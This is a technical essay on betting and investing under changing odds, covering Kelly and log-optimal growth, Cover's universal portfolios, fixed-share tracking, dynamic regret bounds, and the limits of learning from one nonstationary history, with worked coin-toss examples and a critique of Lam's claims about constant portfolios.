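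In the horse race, if the true probabilities in round t are p(t) and the bettor believes q(t), their expected shortfall in log wealth over n rounds is the sum of the relative entropies D(p(t)‖q(t)). They match the log-optimal growth rate only if the average of these terms tends to zero. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning and the horses swap roles from time to time. A bettor who takes 100 races to notice each swap falls about 8.1 nats per regime behind one who always knows the probabilities and earns 0.020 nats per race. The slower bettor makes money only if regimes last more than about 400 races.

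The rival must also have no better information than the bettor. A rival with a reliable tip before each toss of the fair coin could stake everything before heads and nothing before tails, and their wealth would grow at 0.203 nats per round. The proof also requires that whatever the bettor knows in one round remains available to them in all later rounds.

The basic model assumes free trading, although a bettor facing changing odds may need to adjust their portfolio constantly. Iyengar and Cover add proportional costs to the horse race. The best policy is to place the same orders as if trading were free and accept whatever portfolio results after costs. With three equally likely horses that pay six times the stake, a 20% cost on every purchase and sale reduces the growth rate from 0.693 to 0.423 nats per race. Their proof works because every bettor enters each race with all their wealth in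 the previous winner, whatever they bet before. It doesn't carry over to ordinary markets, where this isn't true.

Even a bettor who meets all these assumptions might have other aims than growth, as the economist Paul Samuelson objected.

### When a constant stake is good enough

Following the odds from round to round takes a great deal of information, but a fixed portfolio does just as well when returns are independent with the same distribution in every round. *A Note on Universal Bilinear Portfolios* (2019) explains that the log-optimal strategy is then a constant-rebalanced portfolio, in which the investor trades after each round to restore the same percentages. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (2022) describes a similar correspondence with prediction, in which competing with constant-rebalanced portfolios is equivalent to competing with forecasters who treat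 the rounds as independent and identically distributed.

Duy Khanh Lam claims much more in two working papers. *Sequential Portfolio Selection under Latent Side Information-Dependence Structure* (2025) argues that in any stationary market some constant portfolio matches the long-run growth rate of the log-optimal strategy, even if the log-optimal investor also sees side information such as news or oil prices. Lam presents this as overturning a common belief, including Algoet's 1992 conjecture. He explicitly applies the claim to stationary Markov chains and to independent rounds in which the side information arrives just before the returns.

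Simple versions of the coin game contradict it.

| Game | Growth with the best constant stake | Growth with log-optimal betting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Chance of heads alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Chance of heads falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over 1,000 rounds | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Pairs of tosses: the first is fair, the second copies it | 0.006 | 0.104 |
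| Each toss repeats the last with probability 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.157 |
| Fair coin with a reliable tip before each toss | 0.006 | 0.203 |

The repeating coin is a stationary, ergodic Markov chain with positive returns, the kind of market Lam has in mind, yet the log-optimal player's wealth grows about 25 times as fast as that of anyone with a constant stake. The gap is even wider in the game with tips, where the rounds are independent.

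The proof goes wrong where it treats the returns in round n and round 1 as having the same distribution given the same information. Stationarity doesn't imply this. A player who has seen round 1 knows its result but not the result of round 100. Read literally, the proof constructs the constant portfolio that would have been best in round 1. In the coin game, a player whose first toss was heads would then stake everything in every later round.

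The claim also holds for some returns that aren't independent. If a bettor's forecasts for the next round converge, so that the best stake converges too, a constant stake can match the log-optimal growth rate. This happens under the hidden bias, where the right constant is 100% or zero depending on the coin. Lam allows the constant to vary between histories in this way. The forecasts for a repeating coin, however, never converge, because they change every time the coin does.

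In *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment*, Lam (2025) observes that constant portfolios miss patterns in time and proposes a repeating cycle of k portfolios, for example one for each day of the trading week. He considers markets in which successive blocks of k rounds are independent and share the same joint distribution, but rounds within a block may depend on each other. He claims that the best cycle has the highest growth rate of all strategies in such markets.

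This is correct if the rounds within a block are independent too. With the seasonal coin, for example, staking 70% in odd rounds and 25% in even ones achieves the full 0.027. The claim fails for the pairs of tosses in the table. Each toss is fair on its own, so the best cycle stakes 25% both times and grows at 0.006, while a player who watches the first toss knows the second and grows at 0.104. Expected log growth over a block is a sum with one term per round, so dependence within the block doesn't affect which cycle is best in advance. The proof's key inequality compares the best cycle only with other portfolios fixed before the block begins, but a rival can adjust its bets during the block.

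Lam also tested a version that learns its portfolios as it goes, using 6,798 days of market data. With a suitable cycle length, it ended with more wealth than the best constant portfolio chosen in hindsight. Lam takes this as a sign of real patterns in the returns, but appears to have tuned the cycle length on the same data. Lam also cites the fact that the best cycle in hindsight beats the best constant portfolio by more as the cycle length k grows. This is weaker evidence, because a cycle can always repeat the same portfolio, so the best cycle never does worse in hindsight, even on patternless data.

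## Learning the odds while they change

Unlike Algoet and Cover's log-optimal bettor, most bettors have to estimate the odds from past results, and older results become misleading when the odds change. The growth they lose by having to learn the odds depends on how fast the odds change, and it can be calculated for several kinds of change.

### Betting as forecasting

Suppose a coin pays even money on either side. A bettor who puts a fraction q of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails multiplies it by 2q if heads comes up and by 2(1 − q) if tails does. After T rounds, starting from one unit,

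ln(wealth) = T ln 2 + ln q(1) + ln q(2) + … + ln q(T),

where q(t) is the fraction that was on the winning side in round t. With its sign reversed, the sum of the ln q(t) terms is the log loss, a standard score for probability forecasts. The bettor's fractions amount to a forecast, and the forecaster with the lowest log loss is the richest bettor. As in Kelly's horse race, the payoffs affect everyone who bets in this way equally, so the gap between two bettors' log wealth is always the gap between their log losses. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, use a further equivalence: log loss is also the length of the data after compression, so methods for compressing files double as methods for betting.

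Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf give the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With Kelly's proportional bets, wealth grows at 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082 nats per round.

### Bayes' rule as a transfer of wealth

Suppose the bettor knows only that the chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. They could give $50 to each of two managers, one who always bets as if the chance were 0.7 and the other as if it were 0.3.

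| Result | Manager who believes 0.7 | Manager who believes 0.3 | Total | First manager's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | $50.00 | $50.00 | $100.00 | 50% |
| heads | $70.00 | $30.00 | $100.00 | 70% |
| heads | $98.00 | $18.00 | $116.00 | 84% |
| tails | $58.80 | $25.20 | $84.00 | 70% |

The last column is also the probability of the 0.7 hypothesis under Bayes' rule after each toss, starting from even odds. This is because each toss multiplies a manager's money by twice the probability the manager gave to the result, and Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that same probability, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A single Bayesian who bets the weighted average forecast therefore places the same total bets as the two managers combined.

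Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same process in a market where traders bet against each other. If everyone uses Kelly's rule, the market price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, and each result moves money between them according to Bayes' rule. In one simulation, 100 traders who never changed their beliefs bet on an event that happened in 10 of 15 rounds. The distribution of wealth across their beliefs then followed the distribution a single Bayesian would have had for the event's probability.

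The example of the managers also shows how far behind a Bayesian bettor can fall. The bettor's total is never less than the better manager's money, and that manager began with half. So the bettor's final log wealth is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats below what it would have been if they had given that manager everything. This shortfall against a strategy chosen in hindsight is called regret. In general, it is at most ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the best hypothesis, for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an adversary. Koolen and de Rooij point out that such a mixture also never does better than its best member.

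### An unknown but constant coin

If the chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, each value has an initial weight of zero, so the bound ln(1/w) is infinite. But after T tosses, every value within about 1/√T of the best one has done nearly as well. Together these values started with about 1/√T of the money, so the regret is about ln √T, or half of ln T.

A common version bets a fraction (h + ½)/(n + 1) of wealth on heads after h heads in n tosses. This is the Bayesian forecast for an initial weighting called Beta(½, ½), which slightly favours extreme values. Its regret over T rounds is about ½ ln T + 0.23 nats, unless nearly all the tosses come up the same way. The regret is 3.7 nats over 1,000 rounds and 4.8 over 10,000, or 0.0037 and 0.0005 nats per round. These losses are small for a coin on which someone who knows the bias would gain 0.082 nats per round.

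Thomas Cover extended the idea from coins to markets in 1991. As Cover (1996) explains in *Universal Portfolios*, the investor imagines one manager for each constant-rebalanced portfolio b. If S(b) is the growth of manager b's money so far, the investor's next portfolio is

∫ b S(b) db / ∫ S(b) db,

the average of all portfolios weighted by their past success. Written out as a product, the investor's growth factors cancel in sequence, and the final wealth is simply the average of S(b) over all b. An average of exponentials grows at nearly the rate of its largest member, so the investor eventually matches the growth rate of the best constant portfolio.

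With two assets, the universal portfolio ends with about √(2π/(nJ)) times the wealth of the best constant portfolio after n rounds, where J measures how sharply the growth rate falls as the portfolio moves away from the best one. In the game with factors 1.5 and 0.6 and the option of holding cash, J is about 0.2 when half the tosses are heads. After 1,000 such tosses, the best constant stake, 25%, has multiplied wealth by about 500, and the universal portfolio has multiplied it by about 90. Lam complains that an average always trails the maximum, and readers who care more about final wealth than about growth rates may agree.

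Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, removed the conditions on returns. With the Beta(½, ½) weighting or its equivalent for more assets, regret is at most

((m − 1)/2) ln(n + 1) + ln 2

for m assets and any sequence of returns whatever. Horse races turn out to be the hardest markets, since they come closest to this bound. The method is still in use. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) applies Cover's portfolio to statistical testing, where an analyst bets against a hypothesis and treats large winnings as evidence that it is false.

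### When the best strategy moves

These results hold even if the odds change, but they guarantee performance only relative to the best constant strategy, which may then be poor.

Suppose the even-money coin alternates between a 0.7 and a 0.3 chance of heads. A bettor who always knows the current bias gains 0.082 nats per round, or 82 nats over 1,000 rounds. The best constant plan puts half on each side and gains nothing. If 500 of the tosses are heads, the bettor who averages all past data with the Beta(½, ½) weighting loses 3.7 nats. Their regret per round against the best constant plan is tiny, as promised, but they are left with 2.5% of their starting money.

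The order of the tosses doesn't affect this bettor's final wealth. Cover's portfolio has the same property, which he presents as an advantage because a crash like that of 1929 does no more harm than the same bad days scattered among good ones. For the same reason, the portfolio can't benefit from good days coming in runs.

A Bayesian who is certain that the bias is permanently 0.7 or permanently 0.3 does much worse, losing about 0.087 nats per round. In a 0.7 regime, the log of the odds between the two hypotheses moves towards 0.7 by about 0.34 nats per toss, so after 100 rounds the odds are about 500 trillion to one. When the bias switches, the evidence takes about another 100 rounds to balance again, and by then the new regime is over.

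### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem by adding one line to Bayes' rule. Their fixed-share algorithm keeps one weight per hypothesis and, for the two-bias coin, repeats four steps each round:

1. Bet the weighted average forecast. With weights of 0.98 on the 0.7 hypothesis and 0.02 on the other, this puts 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 69.2% on heads.
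2. After the toss, multiply each weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the result. Tails turns the weights into 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.294 and 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014.
3. Divide by their sum, so that they add up to one again. They are now 0.955 and 0.045.
4. Move a fixed fraction α of each weight to the other hypothesis. With α = 0.01, the weights become 0.945 and 0.055.

The second and third steps apply Bayes' rule. The fourth step, which is added to the rule, keeps every weight at or above α, so the odds against the hypothesis with less weight never exceed 99 to one. After a switch, the weights become equal after about 14 rounds of typical results. The minimum weight works like the few slow-growing cells in a bacterial colony.

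The regret bound comes from counting managers again. Imagine one for every possible sequence of hypotheses over the T rounds. With k hypotheses, a manager's initial share is 1/k for the first round, times 1 − α for each later round without a switch and α/(k − 1) for each switch. Fixed share places the same bets as this enormous group, though it stores only k weights. A manager who switches s times, always at the right moment, starts with a known share of the money, and the regret against that manager is at most the negative logarithm of the share:

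ln k + s ln(k − 1) + s ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − s) ln(1/(1 − α)).

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) gives Herbster and Warmuth's result in an equivalent form. The bound is lowest when α equals the actual frequency of switches, s/(T − 1). For two hypotheses, each switch then adds about 1 + ln L nats to the bound, where L is the average length of a regime.

If the coin switches every 100 rounds, a bettor who knows the bias earns 8.2 nats per regime, and fixed share earns at most 5.6 nats less. Fixed share therefore earns at least about 0.026 nats per round on average. This lower bound is positive whenever regimes last longer than about 62 rounds.

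A bad choice of α adds a fixed amount to the bound every round. With 100-round regimes, setting α to 0.05 instead of 0.01 adds 0.025 nats per round, which removes nearly all of the guarantee, while setting it ten times too low, at 0.001, adds only 0.014. Bettors who don't know how often the odds switch can also average over possible values of α. Bousquet showed in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that the extra loss from averaging is no more than that from learning the bias of one unknown coin, about half of ln T in total, though averaging requires more memory.

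Others had studied the problem for log loss. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) lists 1996 work by Willems among the pioneering papers and credits Herbster and Warmuth with an algorithm that works for a wide range of scoring rules.

### Why a failed guarantee need not mean a loss

With a switch every 20 rounds, the informed bettor earns only 1.6 nats per regime, and the bound allows fixed share to earn up to 4.0 nats less than that. A fixed-share bettor's wealth could therefore shrink by up to 0.116 nats per round. The bound is too weak here to show whether that wealth would actually grow or shrink.

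Suppose switches occur at random, with a 5% chance after each round, and the bettor sets α = 0.05. Fixed share is now the exact Bayesian forecast: the fraction q that the bettor puts on heads is the true chance of heads given all earlier tosses. Expected log growth in the next round is then

ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

the relative entropy between q and a fair coin, which is never negative. A bettor with correct probabilities at even odds can have bad luck but can't have a negative long-run rate. Even someone who looked only at the previous toss would know that the next has a 57.2% chance of matching it, which is worth 0.010 nats per round. Using the whole history, the Bayesian earns about 0.028. With a 1% chance of switching, the figure is about 0.057, roughly twice the guarantee for regimes of that length.

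The bound is loose because Koolen and de Rooij derive it by counting only the money of a single manager, who follows one sequence of hypotheses, and dropping all the others from the total. But a manager who switches two rounds late does almost as well as one with perfect timing, and there are many such managers when switches are frequent.

This argument requires correct probabilities. If someone who had seen the bettor's algorithm chose the odds to defeat it, the bettor could lose money, and only the bound would still hold.

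### How much to remember

A method built on switches between a few hypotheses doesn't suit odds that drift slowly. A simpler approach is to bet the frequency of heads in the last W tosses, ignoring earlier ones. The estimate is noisy if W is small and outdated if W is large.

Suppose the chance of heads is near one half and moves steadily by δ per round. The sampling variance of the frequency is about 1/(4W). The average toss in the window is about W/2 rounds old, so the estimate lags by δW/2. Near one half, an error of e in the estimated chance costs about 2e² nats per round, so the expected cost is

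2 × [1/(4W) + (δW/2)²] = 1/(2W) + δ²W²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives W³ = 1/(2δ²). For δ = 0.001, the best window is about 80 rounds.

| Window | Cost of sampling error | Cost of lag | Total, nats per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.0250 | 0.0002 | 0.0252 |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 0.0008 | 0.0133 |
| 80 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 | 0.0095 |
| 160 | 0.0031 | 0.0128 | 0.0159 |
| 320 | 0.0016 | 0.0512 | 0.0528 |

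The bettor loses about 0.01 nats of growth per round for as long as the drift continues, however much data they have collected. With the best window, the loss is 0.945 × δ^(2/3), so halving the speed of the drift reduces it by only 37%.

Whether a loss of 0.01 nats per round is large depends on how much growth the learner would gain by knowing the odds exactly. If the chance of heads moves back and forth between 0.3 and 0.7 at this speed, exact knowledge would add about 0.027 nats per round, and the learner keeps most of that. If the chance ranges only between 0.4 and 0.6, exact knowledge would add 0.007 nats, which is less than the loss, so the learner would do better not to bet, or at least to pull every estimate towards one half.

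Steady drift also reduces growth more than random drift does. If each step of 0.001 goes up or down at random, the steps partly cancel. The variance of the lag is then δ²W/3, the best window is about 870 rounds, and the growth rate falls by only 0.0012 nats per round.

Some bettors discount old data unintentionally. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated cautious traders who stake only a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends. The market price then followed the event's past frequency, with each round counting 4% less than the one after it. This weighting has the same sampling error and average age of data as a window of 49 rounds. The event's probability was constant in the simulation, so the discounting only made the price more volatile. If the probability had drifted steadily by about 0.002 per round, this discount rate would have been close to ideal.

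### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions with few or no assumptions about the data. Researchers in this field compare a learner with a strategy that can change every round, and call the learner's shortfall dynamic regret. No learner can keep this small against every possible strategy, since one of them bets everything on the right side each time. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much the comparison strategy, or the environment, changes.

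*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) limits how much the environment can change. In its model, each round has a cost function, which gives the expected cost of every action. In betting, the action is the fraction on heads and the cost is expected log loss. (The results require bounded costs, so the bettor must always keep some money on both sides.) The variation budget V(T) caps the total change over T rounds, where the change from one round to the next is the largest difference between their cost functions for any action. The total can be made up of a few large shocks or many small steps.

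They found that if V(T) grows in proportion to T, the worst-case dynamic regret of every method does too, so the regret per round does not tend to zero. If V(T)/T tends to zero, some method's worst-case dynamic regret per round also tends to zero.

The method can be very simple. Take any algorithm with low regret against the best constant action, and restart it from scratch every Δ rounds. The dynamic regret is then at most

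(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2Δ V(T),

with T/Δ rounded up, where G(Δ) is the algorithm's ordinary regret over Δ rounds. The first term is the price of learning afresh after each restart. The second covers the change within each stretch, during which the algorithm competes with a single fixed action. It is the same trade-off as with the window. If Δ grows without limit but more slowly than T/V(T), both terms vanish per round.

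With the best choice of Δ, the worst-case loss per round is of order (V(T)/T)^(1/3) or (V(T)/T)^(1/2), depending on how sharply losses curve around the best action and on what the learner observes. Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates. Their choice of Δ requires knowing the budget in advance. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) presents a method that achieves the one-third rate without that knowledge when the learner sees only noisy values of the loss.

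They also illustrate that a constant action can be a weak benchmark. In one example, the loss from action x is x² for the first half of the game and x² − 2x for the second, so the best action is 0 and then 1. The best constant action, ½, is suboptimal in every round, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of switching from 0 to 1, although the environment changes only once.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

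Recent work measures change by the path length P(T), the total distance the comparison strategy moves. For general convex losses, the best possible dynamic regret is of order √(T(1 + P(T))). Under steady drift of δ per round, P(T) is δT, so the regret per round is of order √δ, or about 0.03 for δ = 0.001. Log loss is more sharply curved, so small errors add less loss, and a bettor should be able to do better. The window calculation suggests regret per round of order δ^(2/3), or 0.01 for the same δ.

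Baby and Wang proved a bound of this kind in 2021, with dynamic regret of order T^(1/3) P(T)^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Their proof was intricate, and the bound grew as d^(10/3), where d is the number of quantities to learn. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduced this factor to d with a version of fixed share. The learner keeps a weight on every point of a continuous range. Each round, it updates the weights by each point's loss and mixes in a fraction 1/T of the original bell-shaped weighting. It doesn't need to know the path length. The result covers logistic loss, which is the log loss of a coin whose bias stays away from 0 and 1. The main drawback is computing time, which for some problems grows with the length of the history.

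The same paper cites a matching lower bound for squared loss, in terms of T and P(T). In the worst case, therefore, no algorithm can remove the permanent shortfall caused by steady drift. Constants and logarithmic factors matter to a real bettor, but these theorems give little information about them.

*From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) connects drift to switching more directly. Its proof replaces a smoothly moving comparison strategy with a random one that changes rarely but has the same average. For example, a chance of heads that climbs slowly from 0.50 to 0.52 could be replaced by a single jump between those values at a random time. Larger jumps mean fewer switches, each of which adds to the regret, but a worse fit, and the best balance again gives T^(1/3) P(T)^(2/3). Any algorithm with a switching guarantee, such as fixed share, can therefore also handle drift. For losses like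 log loss, the factor for d falls further, to d^(2/3).

Other papers bring the theory closer to actual investing. *Universal Dynamic Portfolios* (2026) notes that most research on learning portfolios still uses the best single portfolio as its standard, and studies dynamic regret instead. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) adds a fixed penalty each time the learner changes its action, much like a fixed fee per trade. One established method for avoiding these penalties has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, unless it restarts, and restarting at fixed intervals still falls short of the best rate. The paper's algorithm nearly matches the rate achievable without penalties when the comparison strategy changes in occasional jumps.

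### When the cost of learning disappears

*A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) also assumes a version of the condition V(T)/T → 0, for problems with many local optima. There, "stationarity" refers to points with no downhill direction, not to probabilities. In general, however much data a learner has, its shortfall per round relative to someone who always knows the current odds vanishes only if change becomes rarer or smaller.

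If the changes keep getting smaller, the loss in growth rate can shrink even though the odds never settle. Suppose the chance of heads moves up and down between fixed limits by 0.01/√t in round t. The steps add up to an unlimited distance, so the chance never stops crossing the whole range. But with the best window, the loss falls from about 0.0095 nats per round at round 100 to 0.0020 at round 10,000 and 0.0004 at round one million.

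Fixed share also works when changes are rarer. In the earlier game of doubling regimes, where the chance of heads alternates between 0.615 and 0.5, only four switches occur in the first 31,000 rounds. Over those rounds, fixed share over the two chances falls at most about 40 nats behind the informed bettor, or 0.0013 per round, and the per-round figure keeps falling. The learner's average growth rate therefore catches up with the informed bettor's, although neither rate converges.

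The one large exception to this lesson is change that follows a rule the bettor can learn. The chance of heads in the seasonal game alternates between 0.6 and 0.5, so its variation budget grows in proportion to T. Yet a bettor who suspects that odd and even rounds differ can run one universal portfolio on the odd rounds and another on the even rounds. Cover and Ordentlich's bound covers this case, and k separate portfolios lose at most k times as much log wealth to learning as one does. Separate stakes gain 0.005 nats per round over the best single stake, which makes up for the second portfolio's worst-case learning loss after about 800 rounds. Lam's learning version of his repeating cycle works the same way. However, the bettor has to guess the cycle's length, and each extra position in the cycle adds another unknown coin to learn.

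## What can be learned from one changing history

Fixed share and other methods for changing odds have guarantees that depend on how much the odds change, which a learner with a single history rarely knows. The assumptions it can safely make determine what it can still learn. Stationarity with unknown probabilities is the strongest assumption mathematicians have studied for this problem, and they have since weakened it in several ways.

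### Predicting a stationary process

Suppose a coin's tosses form a stationary and ergodic process, and the learner knows nothing else about them. If the next toss depends only on the last N, the learner can estimate the probability of heads by finding every earlier place where the last N results occurred and calculating how often heads came next. By Birkhoff's theorem, this frequency converges to the true probability. For the coin that repeats its last result with probability 0.9, heads follows heads in about 90% of cases.

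But the next toss might depend on the entire past. The learner then has to match longer patterns as the record grows, but a given pattern of 20 fair tosses comes up only about once in a million rounds. How quickly the patterns can safely lengthen depends on the unknown process. In 1978 Donald Ornstein found a scheme that works for every stationary ergodic process with finitely many outcomes. It estimates the probabilities for the outcome at one fixed time from a record that reaches further and further back, and with probability one the estimates converge to the true probabilities given the whole infinite past. In *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998) describe later versions for more general outcomes, including a simpler one of their own, but call all these algorithms "terribly unwieldy".

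Ornstein's learner forecasts one fixed moment using more and more of the past. A bettor needs a good forecast before every round, and David Bailey and Boris Ryabko showed that no method can provide this for all stationary ergodic processes, even with only two outcomes.

Györfi and colleagues give a short proof, based on Ryabko's. A hidden counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 upwards, it either rises by one or drops back to 0 at each step, with equal probability. Each number has a permanent label, and the learner sees only the labels. The numbers 0 and 1 have label 0, and the even numbers from 2 upwards have label 1. An adversary who knows the learner's method chooses the labels for the odd numbers from 3 upwards in advance.

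When the counter first reaches an even number 2k, the learner forecasts the chance that the next label will be 1. If this forecast is more likely to be below 1/4 than above it, the adversary labels the number 2k + 1 with a 1, which makes the true chance 1/2. Otherwise the adversary labels it 0, which makes the true chance zero, because a drop back to 0 also gives the label 0. In both cases the learner is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/8. This holds for every k, so there is at least a 1/8 chance that the learner makes such errors infinitely often.

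These errors are rare, however. The counter visits the number 2k about once in 4ᵏ rounds, so the adversary can force only about ten errors in the first million rounds, which hardly affects a growth rate. Györfi and colleagues point out that a weaker kind of success remains possible, in which large errors become improbable at any given late round. This follows from stationarity, which makes a forecast of round n from the n rounds before it as likely to be wrong as a backward estimate from n past rounds. A bettor who always keeps a little money on both sides loses a limited amount to each error, so their expected growth per round can still approach that of someone who knows the probabilities.

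When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, no method always succeeds at every step. This is true even if the next outcome depends only on the last, because the last may never have occurred before. The usual remedy is to group nearby values into cells and average within each cell. Györfi and colleagues constructed a stationary ergodic process for which, with probability at least one half, a standard version of this method is wrong by 0.5 or more infinitely often. The method works if dependence on the past fades fast enough, but they note that this is difficult to check.

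The class of processes that a single predictor can learn to forecast can't extend much beyond the stationary ones. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) proved that no single predictor works for every process that some stationary predictor can forecast accurately.

### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian can learn any process, stationary or not, provided their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that might happen. This condition, called absolute continuity, means that every event with positive probability under the true distribution Q also has positive probability under the learner's prior P. The learner's forecasts then merge with the true conditional probabilities, with probability one under Q. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* stresses that these forecasts cover the entire future path. The largest difference between the learner's probability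 and the true probability, across all future events, tends to zero.

The condition always holds if the learner gives the true process some positive weight w. As with the imaginary managers, the learner's log wealth is never more than ln(1/w) behind that of someone who knew the process. Suppose a coin pays even money on either side and its chance of heads falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.4 over 1,000 rounds. A bettor who knows the chance of heads in every round typically gains about 20 nats. A learner who gave this exact schedule a weight of one in a million would finish at most 13.8 nats behind.

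Learners with more diffuse beliefs may not meet the condition. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) considers two agents with different prior beliefs about a coin's bias. If both spread their belief smoothly over all values from 0 to 1, they agree on which events have probability zero, so their forecasts merge with each other. But if the bias is exactly 0.7, the true probability that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7 is one, while both agents give it probability zero whatever they observe. Their forecasts of the next toss still converge to 0.7, because forecasting one toss requires much less than forecasting the infinite future.

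Drift can have the same effect. Suppose a learner is certain that the coin is fair, but the chance of heads in round k is 0.5 + 0.2/k. A 1948 theorem of Shizuo Kakutani implies that forecasts for independent tosses like these merge exactly when the squared errors in the chance of heads have a finite sum. The sum is finite here, so the forecasts merge. If 0.2/k is replaced by 0.2/√k, the sum is infinite and the forecasts never merge, although the error for the next toss still shrinks to zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) criticises this condition as restrictive.

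Learners who agree with each other can still be wrong. Suppose a coin's chance of heads switches between 0.7 and 0.3 every 100 rounds. Two bettors who are certain that it never switches will agree most of the time, whatever odds they start with, but both will lose money.

### Fixed rules under changing conditions

Blackwell and Dubins restrict the learner's beliefs, whereas Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, looked for the weakest restriction on the data that still allows learning. In each round the learner sees an input, such as the weather, and predicts an answer. A fixed, unknown rule determines the answer from the input, without noise. The inputs can follow any process. Learning succeeds if the average error tends to zero whatever the rule is.

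Hanneke first considers learners that train on the first n rounds and then predict forever without seeing more answers. His condition concerns sequences of sets of inputs in which each set lies inside the one before and no input belongs to all of them. For each set, the share of inputs that have fallen in it so far varies over time, and the condition uses the highest value to which this share keeps returning. The expectation of that value must tend to zero along every such sequence. Roughly, a fixed share of the inputs must not keep being unlike any that came before. If it did, the rule could assign answers to each new region by tossing a coin, and every learner could only guess there.

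The condition is necessary and sufficient, and every stationary or asymptotically mean stationary process meets it. Some processes without long-run frequencies also meet it. In Hanneke's example, two inputs alternate in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The frequency of each input keeps falling to about one third or less and rising to about two thirds or more, but a learner knows the whole rule once it has seen both inputs.

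The condition fails if the input in round t is the number t. The sets {k, k + 1, k + 2, …} shrink to the empty set as k grows, yet the process eventually enters each of them and never leaves. The same problem arises when the input is the calendar date. If the odds can depend on the date in any way, the odds on past dates carry no information about the odds on future ones.

Learners that see the correct answer after every prediction can handle more processes. Hanneke proved that they can handle a process only if, however the inputs are divided into countably many cells, the number of cells visited in T rounds grows more slowly than T. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that this condition is also sufficient, solving problems for which Hanneke had offered rewards of $5,000 and $1,000.

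Suppose the inputs are 1 once, 2 twice, 3 three times and so on. A learner that stops training will keep encountering new numbers, while one that keeps seeing the answers makes at most one mistake per number, or about 1,414 in the first million rounds.

| Inputs | Stationary? | Learnable from an initial training period? | Learnable with continuing feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent draws from one distribution | yes | yes | yes |
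| Two values in ever longer blocks | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, … | no | no | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | no | no | no |

The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer of the most similar past input, fails on some learnable processes. Blanchard explains that the method can reuse a few misleading inputs any number of times, and fixes this by deleting each past input after two uses. The modified method works when the loss from an error is bounded. If the loss is unbounded, learning is possible only when the process visits finitely many different inputs, and *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that a learner can then do no better than memorise the answers.

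Restricting the rule also helps. If the answer depends on the date but changes only once, a learner that predicts no change until it sees one is wrong only once, even though every date is new. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) examines which classes of rules are learnable under every process. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) shows that, for learners that know the probabilities of the input process, these are exactly the classes that do not contain a certain infinite branching structure.

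None of this covers a rule that drifts, a case Hanneke explicitly leaves aside. He also proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning, however long the record, so the learner has to assume that it does.

### When every hypothesis is false

Most learners don't have the true process among their hypotheses. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) studies how Bayes' rule behaves in that case, for data that may depend on the past in complicated ways. For each hypothesis θ, let h(θ) be the long-run average, per observation, of the true process's log-likelihood minus θ's. Someone who bets according to θ has a growth rate lower by h(θ) than someone who bets according to the true process.

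Shalizi's main assumption is that the average shortfall along a history converges to h(θ) for each hypothesis. Under further conditions on the prior, the posterior density of θ, meaning its weight after the data, shrinks at an exponential rate of

h(θ) − h*,

where h* is the smallest shortfall that the hypotheses can achieve or approach. Belief therefore concentrates on the least wrong hypotheses. The learner's forecast of the next outcome also ends up within a fixed multiple of √h* of the true probabilities.

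The seasonal coin's chance of heads alternates between 0.6 and 0.5. A learner who considers only constant coins settles on 0.55, with a shortfall of 0.005 nats per round. The best constant stake gives up the same amount in that game. A constant 0.7 has a shortfall of 0.055, so its weight relative to 0.55 falls by a factor of about 150 every 100 rounds. The seasonal coin isn't stationary, but Shalizi doesn't assume stationarity. Algoet and Cover prove the convergence he needs for ergodic, asymptotically mean stationary processes, when the hypotheses are Markov chains with limited memory and a condition on the early rounds holds.

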